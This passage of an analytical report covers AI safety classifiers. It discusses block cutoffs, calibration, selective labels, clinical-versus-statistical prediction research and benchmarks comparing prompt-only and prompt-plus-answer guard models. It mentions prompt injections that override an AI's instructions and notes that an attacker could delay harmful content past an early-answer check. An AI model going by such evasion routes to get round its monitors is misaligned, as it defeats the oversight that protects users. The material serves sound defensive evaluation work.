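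In practice, a classifier's error rates would also vary from row to row, because the harmless cases differ. The base rate of harmful answers depends on the model as well as the users. Mishra and colleagues found that, on the same prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers 1.7% of the time, while Google's Gemma models gave them 5.55% of the time on average.

### Where to set the cutoff

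Low precision doesn't settle whether to block flagged requests, because the two kinds of mistake can differ enormously in cost. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless request, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and q the probability that a particular request is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_block, and allowing has an expected cost of qC_miss. Blocking is cheaper when qC_miss is greater than (1 − q)C_block, or

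q > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

With the weights used earlier, 1 for a wrongful block and 5 for a miss, this gives the cutoff of one in six. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cutoff is 1%.

A request flagged by the example's first check has about a 1.9% probability of being dangerous. Blocking on that flag alone is worthwhile if a miss is at least 53 times as bad as a wrongful block. An operator might well accept that ratio for help with a biological weapon, but not for a rude joke. After the second check, the probability is 63%, and blocking is worthwhile even if a miss is only 0.6 times as bad as a wrongful block. About 5 in 995,000 of the requests that the first check passes are dangerous. Blocking those requests too would make sense only if a miss were about 200,000 times as bad.

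The right cutoff depends on how severe the danger is, so a single cutoff can't suit every type of danger. A service could use a low cutoff for weapons and a high one for insults.

The formula also assumes that blocking a harmful request prevents all the harm. If the user can find the same material elsewhere, blocking may prevent only a fraction e of the harm, and the cutoff becomes C_block / (C_block + eC_miss). With C_block = 1, C_miss = 5 and e = 0.5, the cutoff rises from 17% to 29%.

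### When a score is a probability

The cutoff formula works only if q is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 turn out to be dangerous. A classifier can rank requests well without being calibrated. Halving all its scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but a request that had scored 0.3 would drop to 0.15, below the one-in-six cutoff, and the operator would allow it.

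A guard model's score often comes from the probability it assigns to a word such as "unsafe" as the next token. This probability may not match the frequency of danger in a particular service's traffic. *On calibration of modern neural networks* raised the issue for neural networks generally, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) studies it in guard models.

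Even a classifier with perfect calibration on a benchmark can give very inaccurate probabilities in use. Suppose it gives a request a score of 99% on a test set where 53% of prompts are malicious. That score means odds of 99 to 1. The odds were already 1.13 to 1 before the classifier considered the request, so the evidence in the request multiplies them by about 88. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who relied on the uncorrected 99% would block the request at almost any cutoff. The correction assumes that the benchmark's malicious and harmless prompts each resemble their counterparts in live traffic, which is doubtful when researchers have chosen the prompts to be difficult.

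The direct remedy is to label a sample of real traffic, group the requests by score, and adjust each group's scores to match the share of its requests that are dangerous. This takes a lot of labeling when dangerous requests are rare. If a score of 1% is accurate, labelers who read 1,000 requests with that score would expect to find 10 dangerous ones, give or take about 3 by chance.

Some developers instead set the cutoff to flag a fixed share of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method only requires a classifier to rank conversations well by danger, and it keeps the number of refusals manageable. But the cutoff doesn't show how bad the developers consider a miss compared with a false alarm.

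A popular measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one request of each kind, the AUROC does not depend on how many of each there are. Even with only a single cutoff, the prompt classifier in the example has an AUROC of about 0.97, yet 98% of its alarms are false.

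The AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. When one request in 10,000 is dangerous, precision can exceed 50% only at false positive rates below about 0.01%, which is one ten-thousandth of the plot's width. A new classifier could perform far better than the old one in that range and still have almost the same AUROC. AUPRC is more informative for rare events, but a high AUPRC on a benchmark full of malicious prompts doesn't imply a high AUPRC on live traffic.

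### The outcomes that blocking hides

All these calculations depend on knowing which requests were dangerous, but when a filter blocks a request, the model never produces the answer that would show whether blocking was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Programs that assess defendants predict who will miss a court date or commit another crime. A defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so the records show these outcomes only for people whom judges released.

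According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates how likely an outcome is among the kind of people whom earlier decision-makers selected, rather than among everyone who might come along. A classifier trained only on conversations that an old filter allowed would likewise learn little about the requests that the filter blocked, which are the ones where a replacement's accuracy matters most.

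Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalized the problem in 2017. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts how that work and a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm's recommendations with bail judges' decisions. They could do this because cases go to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

In an invented example, one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. Defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so the two groups should be similar. Researchers have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whom it would have jailed. They then compare the remaining 80, whose outcomes are on record, with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court or committed crimes, the algorithm made better use of the same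 number of jail places. The comparison needs no outcomes for jailed defendants, but researchers learn nothing from it about defendants whom even the lenient judge would jail.

Because judges disagree, some defendants go free while similar ones are detained, which creates a natural experiment. A filter with a fixed cutoff blocks the same request every time, so an operator would have to create the variation deliberately, for example by randomly assigning users to a strict or a loose cutoff.

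Another approach fills in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes assuming that a type of case would have turned out badly if experts consistently reject it. For AI filters, that would mean treating a request as dangerous whenever several classifiers flag it. But if the classifiers share a mistake, the filled-in labels would contain the same mistake. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

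### Recovering the missing outcomes

The operator of an AI system can keep a blocked request and give it to the model later, whereas a court can't rerun a defendant's months before trial. If "danger" refers only to what the request asks for, no outcome is missing, because a person can read the request after the filter blocks it.

A silent trial avoids missing outcomes by letting requests through. The new filter records its scores, the model answers as usual, and reviewers can compare scores with answers for both flagged and unflagged requests. Users receive any harmful answers the new filter would have stopped. Leaving an older filter on can prevent this, but the requests it blocks still have no outcome. The trial also works only if the system keeps records. On the contractor platforms that The Next Web describes, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic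 later had to search the raw transcripts.

Random audits require less exposure. Reviewers can read a random sample of the requests that the filter passed to estimate how many dangerous ones it misses. The sample must be very large because misses are rare. In the running example, the first check misses 5 dangerous requests per million, so reading 10,000 passed requests has only about a 5% chance of finding one. Even if reviewers read 30,000 requests from all traffic and found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous requests could plausibly be as high as 100 per million. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding misses by sampling more heavily among requests that scored just below the cutoff, then weighting each sampled request to correct for the uneven selection.

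An operator can also let a small random share of flagged requests through. Releasing 2% of the example's flags would deliver about 102 answers per million requests, around two of them to dangerous requests. That may be acceptable for spam but is hard to justify for weapons.

For severe dangers, a safer method is to generate the answer without delivering it. In the example, this would add about 5,100 hidden answers per million requests, roughly half a percent more than usual. A judge can then label the hidden answers, with the same risk of error as in judging any finished text. The method shows whether the model would have given a harmful answer, but not whether anyone would have used it to do harm.

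A single hidden answer may not show whether a request is dangerous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. When each model answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next token, all but one gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. As the researchers sampled more answers, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily for every model, and some harmful answers appeared only among thousands of samples.

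Suppose a blocked request would get a harmful answer one time in 1,000. A single hidden answer would almost certainly look harmless, so the block would look like a mistake. Under the one-in-six cutoff, it would be a mistake for a user who asks once. But a user who asked more than about 180 times would have a better than one-in-six chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the operator treats all those attempts as a single decision, blocking was correct.

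## What studies of human prediction show

The bail studies, which compared an algorithm's recommendations with judges' decisions, belong to a century-old line of research on whether an expert or a formula makes better use of the facts in a file. In most fields, the formula does at least as well. But these studies compare two forecasts of the same result, and neither forecaster is supposed to know the result yet, so they don't show that an early automatic score will beat a person who reads the finished output. Separate experiments examine how people judge a decision once they know how it turned out.

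### What Meehl compared

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert predictions with those of statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates the conditions of his comparison. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, has a short list of possible answers. The expert and the rule work from the same fixed data. The actuarial rule relies on how often each outcome occurred in past cases, while the expert weighs the data informally. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

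The facts can still come from a person's impressions. According to *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), how someone combines the facts matters, not where they come from. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items included a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and its author chose the weights by judgment. Across the 343 patients, the scale predicted the outcome correctly about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff's true figure was probably even lower, because their expectations seem to have influenced the later ratings of who had recovered.

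The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men paroled from Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the same population, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from Meehl's book, gives the results for two of them. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also skip doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

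Those figures depend on the cutoff. Recht reports that when predicting success required at least ten favorable facts, about 86% of the count's predicted successes and 51% of its predicted failures were correct. At that cutoff, the count did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures.

In another early study, university counselors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. The counselors had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form each student had filled out, and an interview. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. For men, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with actual grades, and the counselors' had a correlation of 0.35. For women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl treated this as a tie in 1954, though he and Grove later called the difference for men significant. The equation's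 correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in men's grades.

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one defined relevance. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate, and Grove and Meehl later counted the exception as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing because nearly all the studies involved predicting reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis or success in training. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

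### The main meta-analyses

Later researchers pooled the studies in meta-analyses. The best known, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

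The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons between clinicians and formulas. Grove and Meehl took the median difference within each study and called a result decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the clinician. The eight had no obvious feature in common, such as a particular field or profession. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

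The meta-analysis included only studies in which the clinician and the formula made predictions about the same people. Both also had to have the same information, or one had to have everything the other had and more. The clinician had the extra information in a majority of the studies, and the formula never did. This strengthens the result as a finding about method, because clinicians who knew more still usually failed to do better than the formula.

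Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In their most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. According to Recht, 52% of the 48 results in that sample favored statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favored the practitioner.

The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with human judgment in predicting job performance, promotion, training results and college grades. Predictions were consistently and substantially worse when people combined the data in their heads. According to the summary on Decision Science News, a formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even compared with experts who knew the job and the organization.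 This is a relative improvement. For example, a correlation that rose from 0.28 to 0.44 would have improved by about this much, but would still leave most of the differences between workers unpredicted.

Until recently, the evidence for using formulas to predict violence and reoffending was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found nine earlier reviews that compared structured risk assessments with unstructured judgment, drawing on 46 original studies of unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of these studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious limitations.

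Viljoen and Goossens (2025) pooled only studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. The 31 studies contained 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, and the advantage remained after they accounted for the risk of bias in the studies. They had registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterward.

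### Doctors against diagnostic rules

Medical diagnosis is the main exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies that tested a scoring rule and a doctor's judgment on the same patients. The conditions included blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections. An objective test later established which patients had the condition.

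For each method, they counted the patients it declared healthy, who might then avoid further tests, and how many of those patients were actually ill. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctor missed a similar proportion of illnesses. The rule missed fewer in two comparisons and more in eight. It never did better on both measures at once.

In five of the 46 comparisons, the doctors already had the rule's result. The published counts for the other 41 can be sorted into the categories from the older reviews. A method counts as better here if it did better on one measure and no worse on the other.

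| Review | Results counted | Formula better | About even | Person better | Each better on one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 47% | 47% | 6% | not applicable |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% | not applicable |
| Sanders and colleagues | 41 | 17% | 39% | 34% | 10% |

The last row is weaker evidence in favor of doctors than it seems. Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the thresholds used. The designers of a rule may set a very low threshold so that it misses almost nobody, which sends more healthy patients for tests. Doctors also have thresholds, but these are unstated and vary from one doctor to the next. Because missed illnesses are uncommon, a small study can easily fail to detect that such a rule misses fewer of them than doctors do. The rule then looks worse because the study finds similar numbers of misses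 but more false alarms.

Study conditions affected the doctors as well. In some of the ankle studies, doctors knew that every patient would get an X-ray, so calling an ankle unbroken carried little risk. Two of the three ankle studies found that the rule flagged more patients than the doctors did. But in a randomized trial where the decision had consequences, emergency physicians ordered X-rays for 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rule. Researchers who calculated a score afterward may also have known who was ill, which would have favored the rules. Of the 31 studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

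Sanders and colleagues excluded studies that applied the rule and the doctor's judgment at different times, such as those comparing a score from the patient's arrival with a diagnosis made after observation and more tests. An earlier review had found that statistical tools for appendicitis gave fewer false alarms than doctors, but most of its studies failed the newer review's criteria because the two judgments were made at different times or on different patients. The difference in false alarms could therefore have come from the method, the timing or the choice of patients.

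Diagnosis also differs from parole in ways that could help the expert. An emergency doctor examines the patient directly, and an X-ray may confirm or rule out a diagnosis within the hour. The review doesn't test whether these advantages explain its results, but they suggest that the findings on parole and hiring may not apply to every kind of judgment.

### Why a formula usually wins

Recht argues that the outcome follows almost automatically from how researchers keep score. They give each prediction p a score S(p, y) once the outcome y is known, then average over all N cases:

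S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

The best policy for cases with identical recorded facts is to make the same prediction for all of them, using whichever prediction gives the best average score across the group. If the score is simple accuracy, that means always predicting the group's more common outcome.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who predicts success for 70 and failure for 30, without knowing which prisoners will succeed, will be right about 58 times (49 successes and 9 failures). The psychiatrist predicts the correct overall failure rate, but makes about 12 fewer correct predictions than the rule because the answers vary between identical cases.

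The rule learns each group's success rate from earlier cases, so the argument holds only if future cases resemble past ones. It also covers only decisions that people agree to judge by averages. An average can hide a rare disaster, but S can weight mistakes by the harm they do, so that one missed weapons request counts as much as thousands of needless refusals. A rule still works best then, but with a lower cutoff. Judging by averages is harder to defend where people disagree about the weights, or where a person is owed an explanation that an average can't provide.

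Weighing facts consistently also matters. A tired or distracted expert may give the same fact more weight one day than the next, while a formula's weights stay the same. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of work in which equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, predicted remarkably well. In their own meta-analysis, formulas with carefully fitted weights did best, but Burgess's count shows that a simple tally can also predict well.

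People are often better at observing facts than at combining them. In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex features of an initial interview. A crude index based on those ratings correlated 0.52 with later progress in a new sample of 47 clients. The same readers' direct predictions of progress had no validity and did not agree with one another.

Formulas also benefit from feedback. Whoever builds one fits it to recorded outcomes, or at least checks it against them. A psychiatrist who advises a parole board may never learn what happened to the prisoner, and when the board refuses parole, there is no outcome to learn from. Grove and Meehl dismiss much clinical experience as anecdote. They recommend counting correct and incorrect predictions, which would improve both formulas and clinical judgment.

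### Broken legs and other failures

Meehl's own example of a formula's weakness involves a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. If Glotz has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows that will lower the probability that he goes to almost zero, but an actuarial table without an entry for broken legs will still give 90%.

Whether such knowledge makes a person more accurate overall depends on how often decisive facts turn up and how reliably the person recognizes them. Over 1,000 Fridays, always predicting that Glotz will go is right 900 times. If an injury keeps Glotz home on five Fridays and an observer notices each time, the observer is right 905 times. But if the observer also predicts that Glotz will stay home on 20 other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, and tiredness doesn't affect whether Glotz goes, Glotz will still go on about 18 of them. The observer's total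 then falls to about 889.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a formula helps only when more than half of the changes are right. About seven of this observer's 25 changes were right. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice unusual things that a formula misses, but Recht quotes him as replying that once a clinician's hunch leads to a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially."

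Meehl's book describes one such check, in which 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. Eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counselors who saw the equation's prediction before giving their own tended to do worse than the equation alone, although this difference was borderline significant. Seeing the equation's predictions did help the weakest counselors, who then predicted as well as the best ones. A formula can therefore improve people's predictions even when their adjustments make its predictions less accurate.

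A formula can fail because it lacks a variable, as in the broken-leg case, or because it was fitted to a different population. Grove and Meehl consider the second concern overrated. They argue that a formula that beats clinicians by 20% in several places could lose half that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead, and that the clinicians' own rules of thumb may transfer just as poorly. They suggest checking a borrowed formula against a few hundred local cases.

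That advice is hard to follow when danger is rare, because a few hundred requests will usually include no dangerous ones. The reassurance about weights may not apply either, because it comes from formulas that add up a few facts, each of which usually points in the same direction. A guard model's score is not a sum of this kind, and a new style of request could change it unpredictably.

Prediction can also fail because users can game it by rewording a prompt in seconds and trying again. Prisoners couldn't game the parole formulas this way, since they can't change the number of offenses on record. The formulas' past results therefore don't show whether prediction would hold up against gaming.

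### Judging after the result is known

In Meehl's comparisons, both forecasts are supposed to be made without knowledge of the outcome. Someone who reviews an incident usually knows how it ended, which can distort their judgment of how risky the situation was beforehand.

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a description of a conflict in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who had not learned the ending gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups different endings, and each ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened.

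Some of this shift could be reasonable, because a result can be evidence about the conditions that produced it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still gave higher probabilities to the ending they had read, an effect called hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of the bias and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with nearly 900 participants and found the bias again.

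Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) studied a related error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that the man recovered and others that he died. Participants rated the same decision as better when it turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. When asked, they generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with nearly 700 people and found a larger effect than the original.

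Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to assess the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, in otherwise identical cases. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

The bias in these experiments affects people's judgments of how likely a result was, or whether a decision was sensible given what people knew at the time. The experiments don't show that looking at an outcome makes people worse at recognizing it. For example, a reader of the Gurkha story who knows that the British won is right about who won.

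The same distinction applies to AI systems. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer in one run out of ten, and a reviewer sees one of the harmful answers. The reviewer can judge well that the answer is harmful, but may also conclude that the prompt was obviously dangerous and that an earlier score of 10% was much too low. That second conclusion is wrong, because 10% is the prompt's actual rate of harm and one bad answer can't show whether the score was calibrated.

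In the branch-deletion case, a reviewer who knows that a colleague lost work will probably rate the request as riskier than a reviewer who sees only the request and the proposed command. Companies that use incident reviews to label requests could therefore train a classifier to overestimate the danger of requests that happened to end badly. Annotators can avoid much of this bias by labeling the request before they see the answer or its consequences. To judge whether the finished answer is harmful, they do need to see it.

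### How far the findings apply to AI requests

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout summarize the research comparing formulas with experts in what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. According to this rule, statistical methods are at least as reliable as human experts at social prediction, and typically more so, "when based on the same evidence." Under that condition, the rule supports using a prompt classifier instead of a person who reads the prompt, or an exchange classifier instead of a person who reads the prompt and the answer. It doesn't support choosing a prompt classifier over an exchange classifier, because both are statistical and the exchange classifier has more evidence.

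It is less clear how a prompt classifier compares with a person who reads the answer. The grade-prediction studies show that a formula with two facts can match or beat a person who has many more. Bishop and Trout also describe a formula that predicts the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters do, using only the weather in the harvest year and the wine's age. A prompt classifier that takes little compute could likewise be more accurate than a hurried reviewer who has the full answer. That advantage would come from the reviewer's poor use of the evidence, though, so the natural next step would be to try a formula that also had the answer.

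Wine and grades may also be poor models for this comparison because the extra information helped only modestly at best in both cases. The model's answer is often more like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a single fact that justifies overriding the prediction. If the model plainly refuses, the chance that its answer is harmful drops to nearly zero, however alarming the request was, so a person who overrules the prompt score after reading the refusal will nearly always be right. Refusals are also common and usually easy to recognize, whereas Meehl's example depended on a rare event.

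Guard models also lack one advantage of the formulas in Meehl's studies, which could be checked against actual outcomes. Burgess, for example, could compare his count with which men had violated parole. Developers usually train a guard model on labels from human annotators or other models, so its consistency improves accuracy only if those labels are mostly right.

Judging an answer sometimes requires understanding whether a set of instructions would work or whether a story conceals a recipe, not just combining a few facts. This is closer to the open-ended questions that Meehl left to clinicians. Recht points out that language models have greatly widened what a machine can read, so the boundary between questions suited to formulas and those left to clinicians has moved since 1954. The meta-analyses can't show where it now lies, because hardly any of their formulas used free text as input.

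The study of case readers suggests dividing the work between reviewers and a fixed rule. Reviewers, human or automated, could answer narrow questions about an exchange, such as whether it contains specific quantities or whether the user has named a target, and the rule would combine their answers. This would keep the reviewers' ability to notice details but remove their inconsistency in weighing them. The improvement was found with 47 clients, however, and may not be as large for chatbot answers.

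The most direct test for AI systems would give a fixed procedure and a person the same material at the same moment, as Anthropic did with its classifier and paid testers. A company that lets reviewers overrule a score can also collect evidence by recording the score, the reviewer's decision and a later independent verdict. If reviewers change 200 decisions and the verdicts support only 60 of the changes, the company would have made fewer mistakes by following the scores. The company needs to count changes that release a flagged request separately from changes that block an unflagged one, because the two kinds of mistake can cause very different amounts of harm.

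## Benchmarks that compare prompts with responses

The studies of experts and formulas compared different methods of prediction while keeping the timing fixed. Mishra and colleagues instead varied the timing, testing the same classifiers on requests alone and on requests with their answers. The classifiers were much more accurate with the answer, though the design of the test probably exaggerates the difference.

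### Labels on requests and on answers

Mishra and colleagues took 6,000 prompts from four public sources. AdvBench supplied plainly harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena ordinary requests from real users. Two other datasets, deepset and xTRam1, mixed harmless prompts with prompt injections, which are texts written to override an AI system's instructions. Seven open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters answered every prompt: three Gemma models from Google, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear verdict on 56 answers, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

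The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. The prompt and answer labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06.

The prompt and response labels could not have agreed much more often than they did. Since 53% of pairs have a malicious prompt and under 4% have a harmful answer, the labels must disagree on at least 49% of pairs. The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful answers were responses to prompts labeled malicious, so the prompt label has very high recall as a predictor of harmful answers, but its precision is only about 7%.

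All the harmful answers came from 509 prompts, or 8.5% of the total. Of these, 159 drew a harmful answer from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven. Models from the same family often gave harmful answers to the same prompts. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave a harmful answer and no other model did.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a label on the prompt can't show which model will fail. That is true of a label that ignores the model, but a company usually knows which model will answer. It could train a classifier on that model's past answers and still score each prompt before the model answers.

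### What reading the answer added

Mishra and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, five existing classifiers on their own data. They always included the response in training, then tested each classifier with and without it. Random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of about 0.036.

| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, prompt and answer | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, prompt and answer |
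|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 0.44 | 0.68 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 49% | 58% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 7% | 75% |

The first four classifiers worked fairly well from the prompt alone. They caught 59% to 67% of harmful answers, but slightly more than half of the answers they flagged were harmless. Both measures improved when the classifiers could see the answer. Llama Guard 3 was nearly useless from the prompt alone, although it was the best classifier once it could see the answer.

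Most of the improvement came early in the answer. With the first 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer AUPRC, even though none had trained on partial answers. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%. Stopping a harmful answer a third of the way through would save computation, but the user might already have seen some harmful content.

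A classifier that receives the answer may still rely mainly on the prompt. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report from the company Astroware AI, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a guard model that scored answers token by token. About 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token. They tested it on 332 prompts, each with a safe answer and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. These results suggest that it was reacting mainly to the prompt, which the two answers shared. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

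The company then built 106,043 new training examples, with a harmful answer to match each safe one. It fine-tuned a copy of the guard on them and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. The average F1 on six benchmarks of harmful answers rose from 72.8 to 83.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Mishra and colleagues found early gains from checking the first third of an answer, which works well if the answer's direction is clear by then. These gains warrant caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, an attacker who knew about the check could ask for a harmless opening and delay the harmful content.

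### Weaknesses in the comparison

The largest gap in the evidence is that Mishra and colleagues trained no classifier on prompts alone. The classifiers they tested had learned to use the answer and then had to work without it. Llama Guard's drop from 0.89 to 0.05 mostly shows how heavily it depended on the answer, so it is weak evidence of how much a prompt can reveal. The other four scores are also probably lower than a classifier trained on prompts alone would achieve.

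Pooling seven models under one score also limits precision. Unless a prompt classifier knows which model will answer, it must give a prompt the same score for all seven. A classifier that flagged exactly the 509 prompts that led to any harmful answer would flag 3,563 prompt-response pairs, of which 1,535 were harmful, for a precision of 43%. The four classifiers' prompt-only precision of 46% to 49%, at lower recall, looks less poor by comparison. A classifier built for one model wouldn't have this limit.

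The datasets also define "malicious" differently. In AdvBench it means a harmful instruction, while in deepset and xTRam1 it means an injection. Deepset and xTRam1 supplied 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, or 84%. A prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a poem is an injection, but the poem is harmless. Much of the disagreement between prompt labels and answer labels may therefore come from these different definitions. The AUPRC results avoid this problem because they use the same truth label for checks with and without the answer. But that label is based on the answer, so the comparison still favors the check that sees the answer.

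False alarms may also matter less than the precision figures suggest. Mishra and colleagues argue that users lose help when a system rejects a prompt that would have received a safe answer. But if the model would have refused anyway, blocking the prompt saves computation and the user loses little, perhaps only a suggested alternative, such as advice for someone locked out of their own Wi-Fi. The study puts refusals and harmless help in the same category, so its labels can't show how many false alarms would have deprived a user of something useful.

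### How far raters agree about finished answers

The two people who labeled 1,050 of the pairs agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66. The raw percentage is high mainly because most answers were clearly safe. The published counts imply that, of the 171 answers at least one person marked as harmful, both marked only 93. If one person's labels were treated as correct, the other's would have an F1 of about 0.70. Gemini's labels had a kappa of 0.83 with one person and 0.67 with the other.

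The fine-tuned Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.81 against Gemini's labels. This was higher than the F1 between the two people's labels, even though their sample had far more harmful answers, which usually makes a high F1 easier to reach. The classifier probably learned, in part, Gemini's particular standard.

Other recent studies also found disagreement between judges. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two models sort the same answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The models agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.62. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared evaluation methods on 100 answers to each of 50 requests, and the methods gave sharply different success rates for the same answers.

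Benchmark labels can also be wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of their guard disagreed with a benchmark. They attributed 19.4% to benchmark mistakes and 18.1% to policy differences, and counted some cases under two causes. A company reviewing its own product's errors has an incentive to blame the labels. But even if the true share of mislabeled cases were half as large, a difference of one or two F1 points between guards would mean little.

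People may find requests easier to label than responses. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a kappa of 0.89 between annotators on 145 newly written prompts. The kappa for finished answers was 0.66, but the comparison is only suggestive because the prompts were mostly deliberate attacks and different people labeled the two sets.

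### Guard models on both tasks

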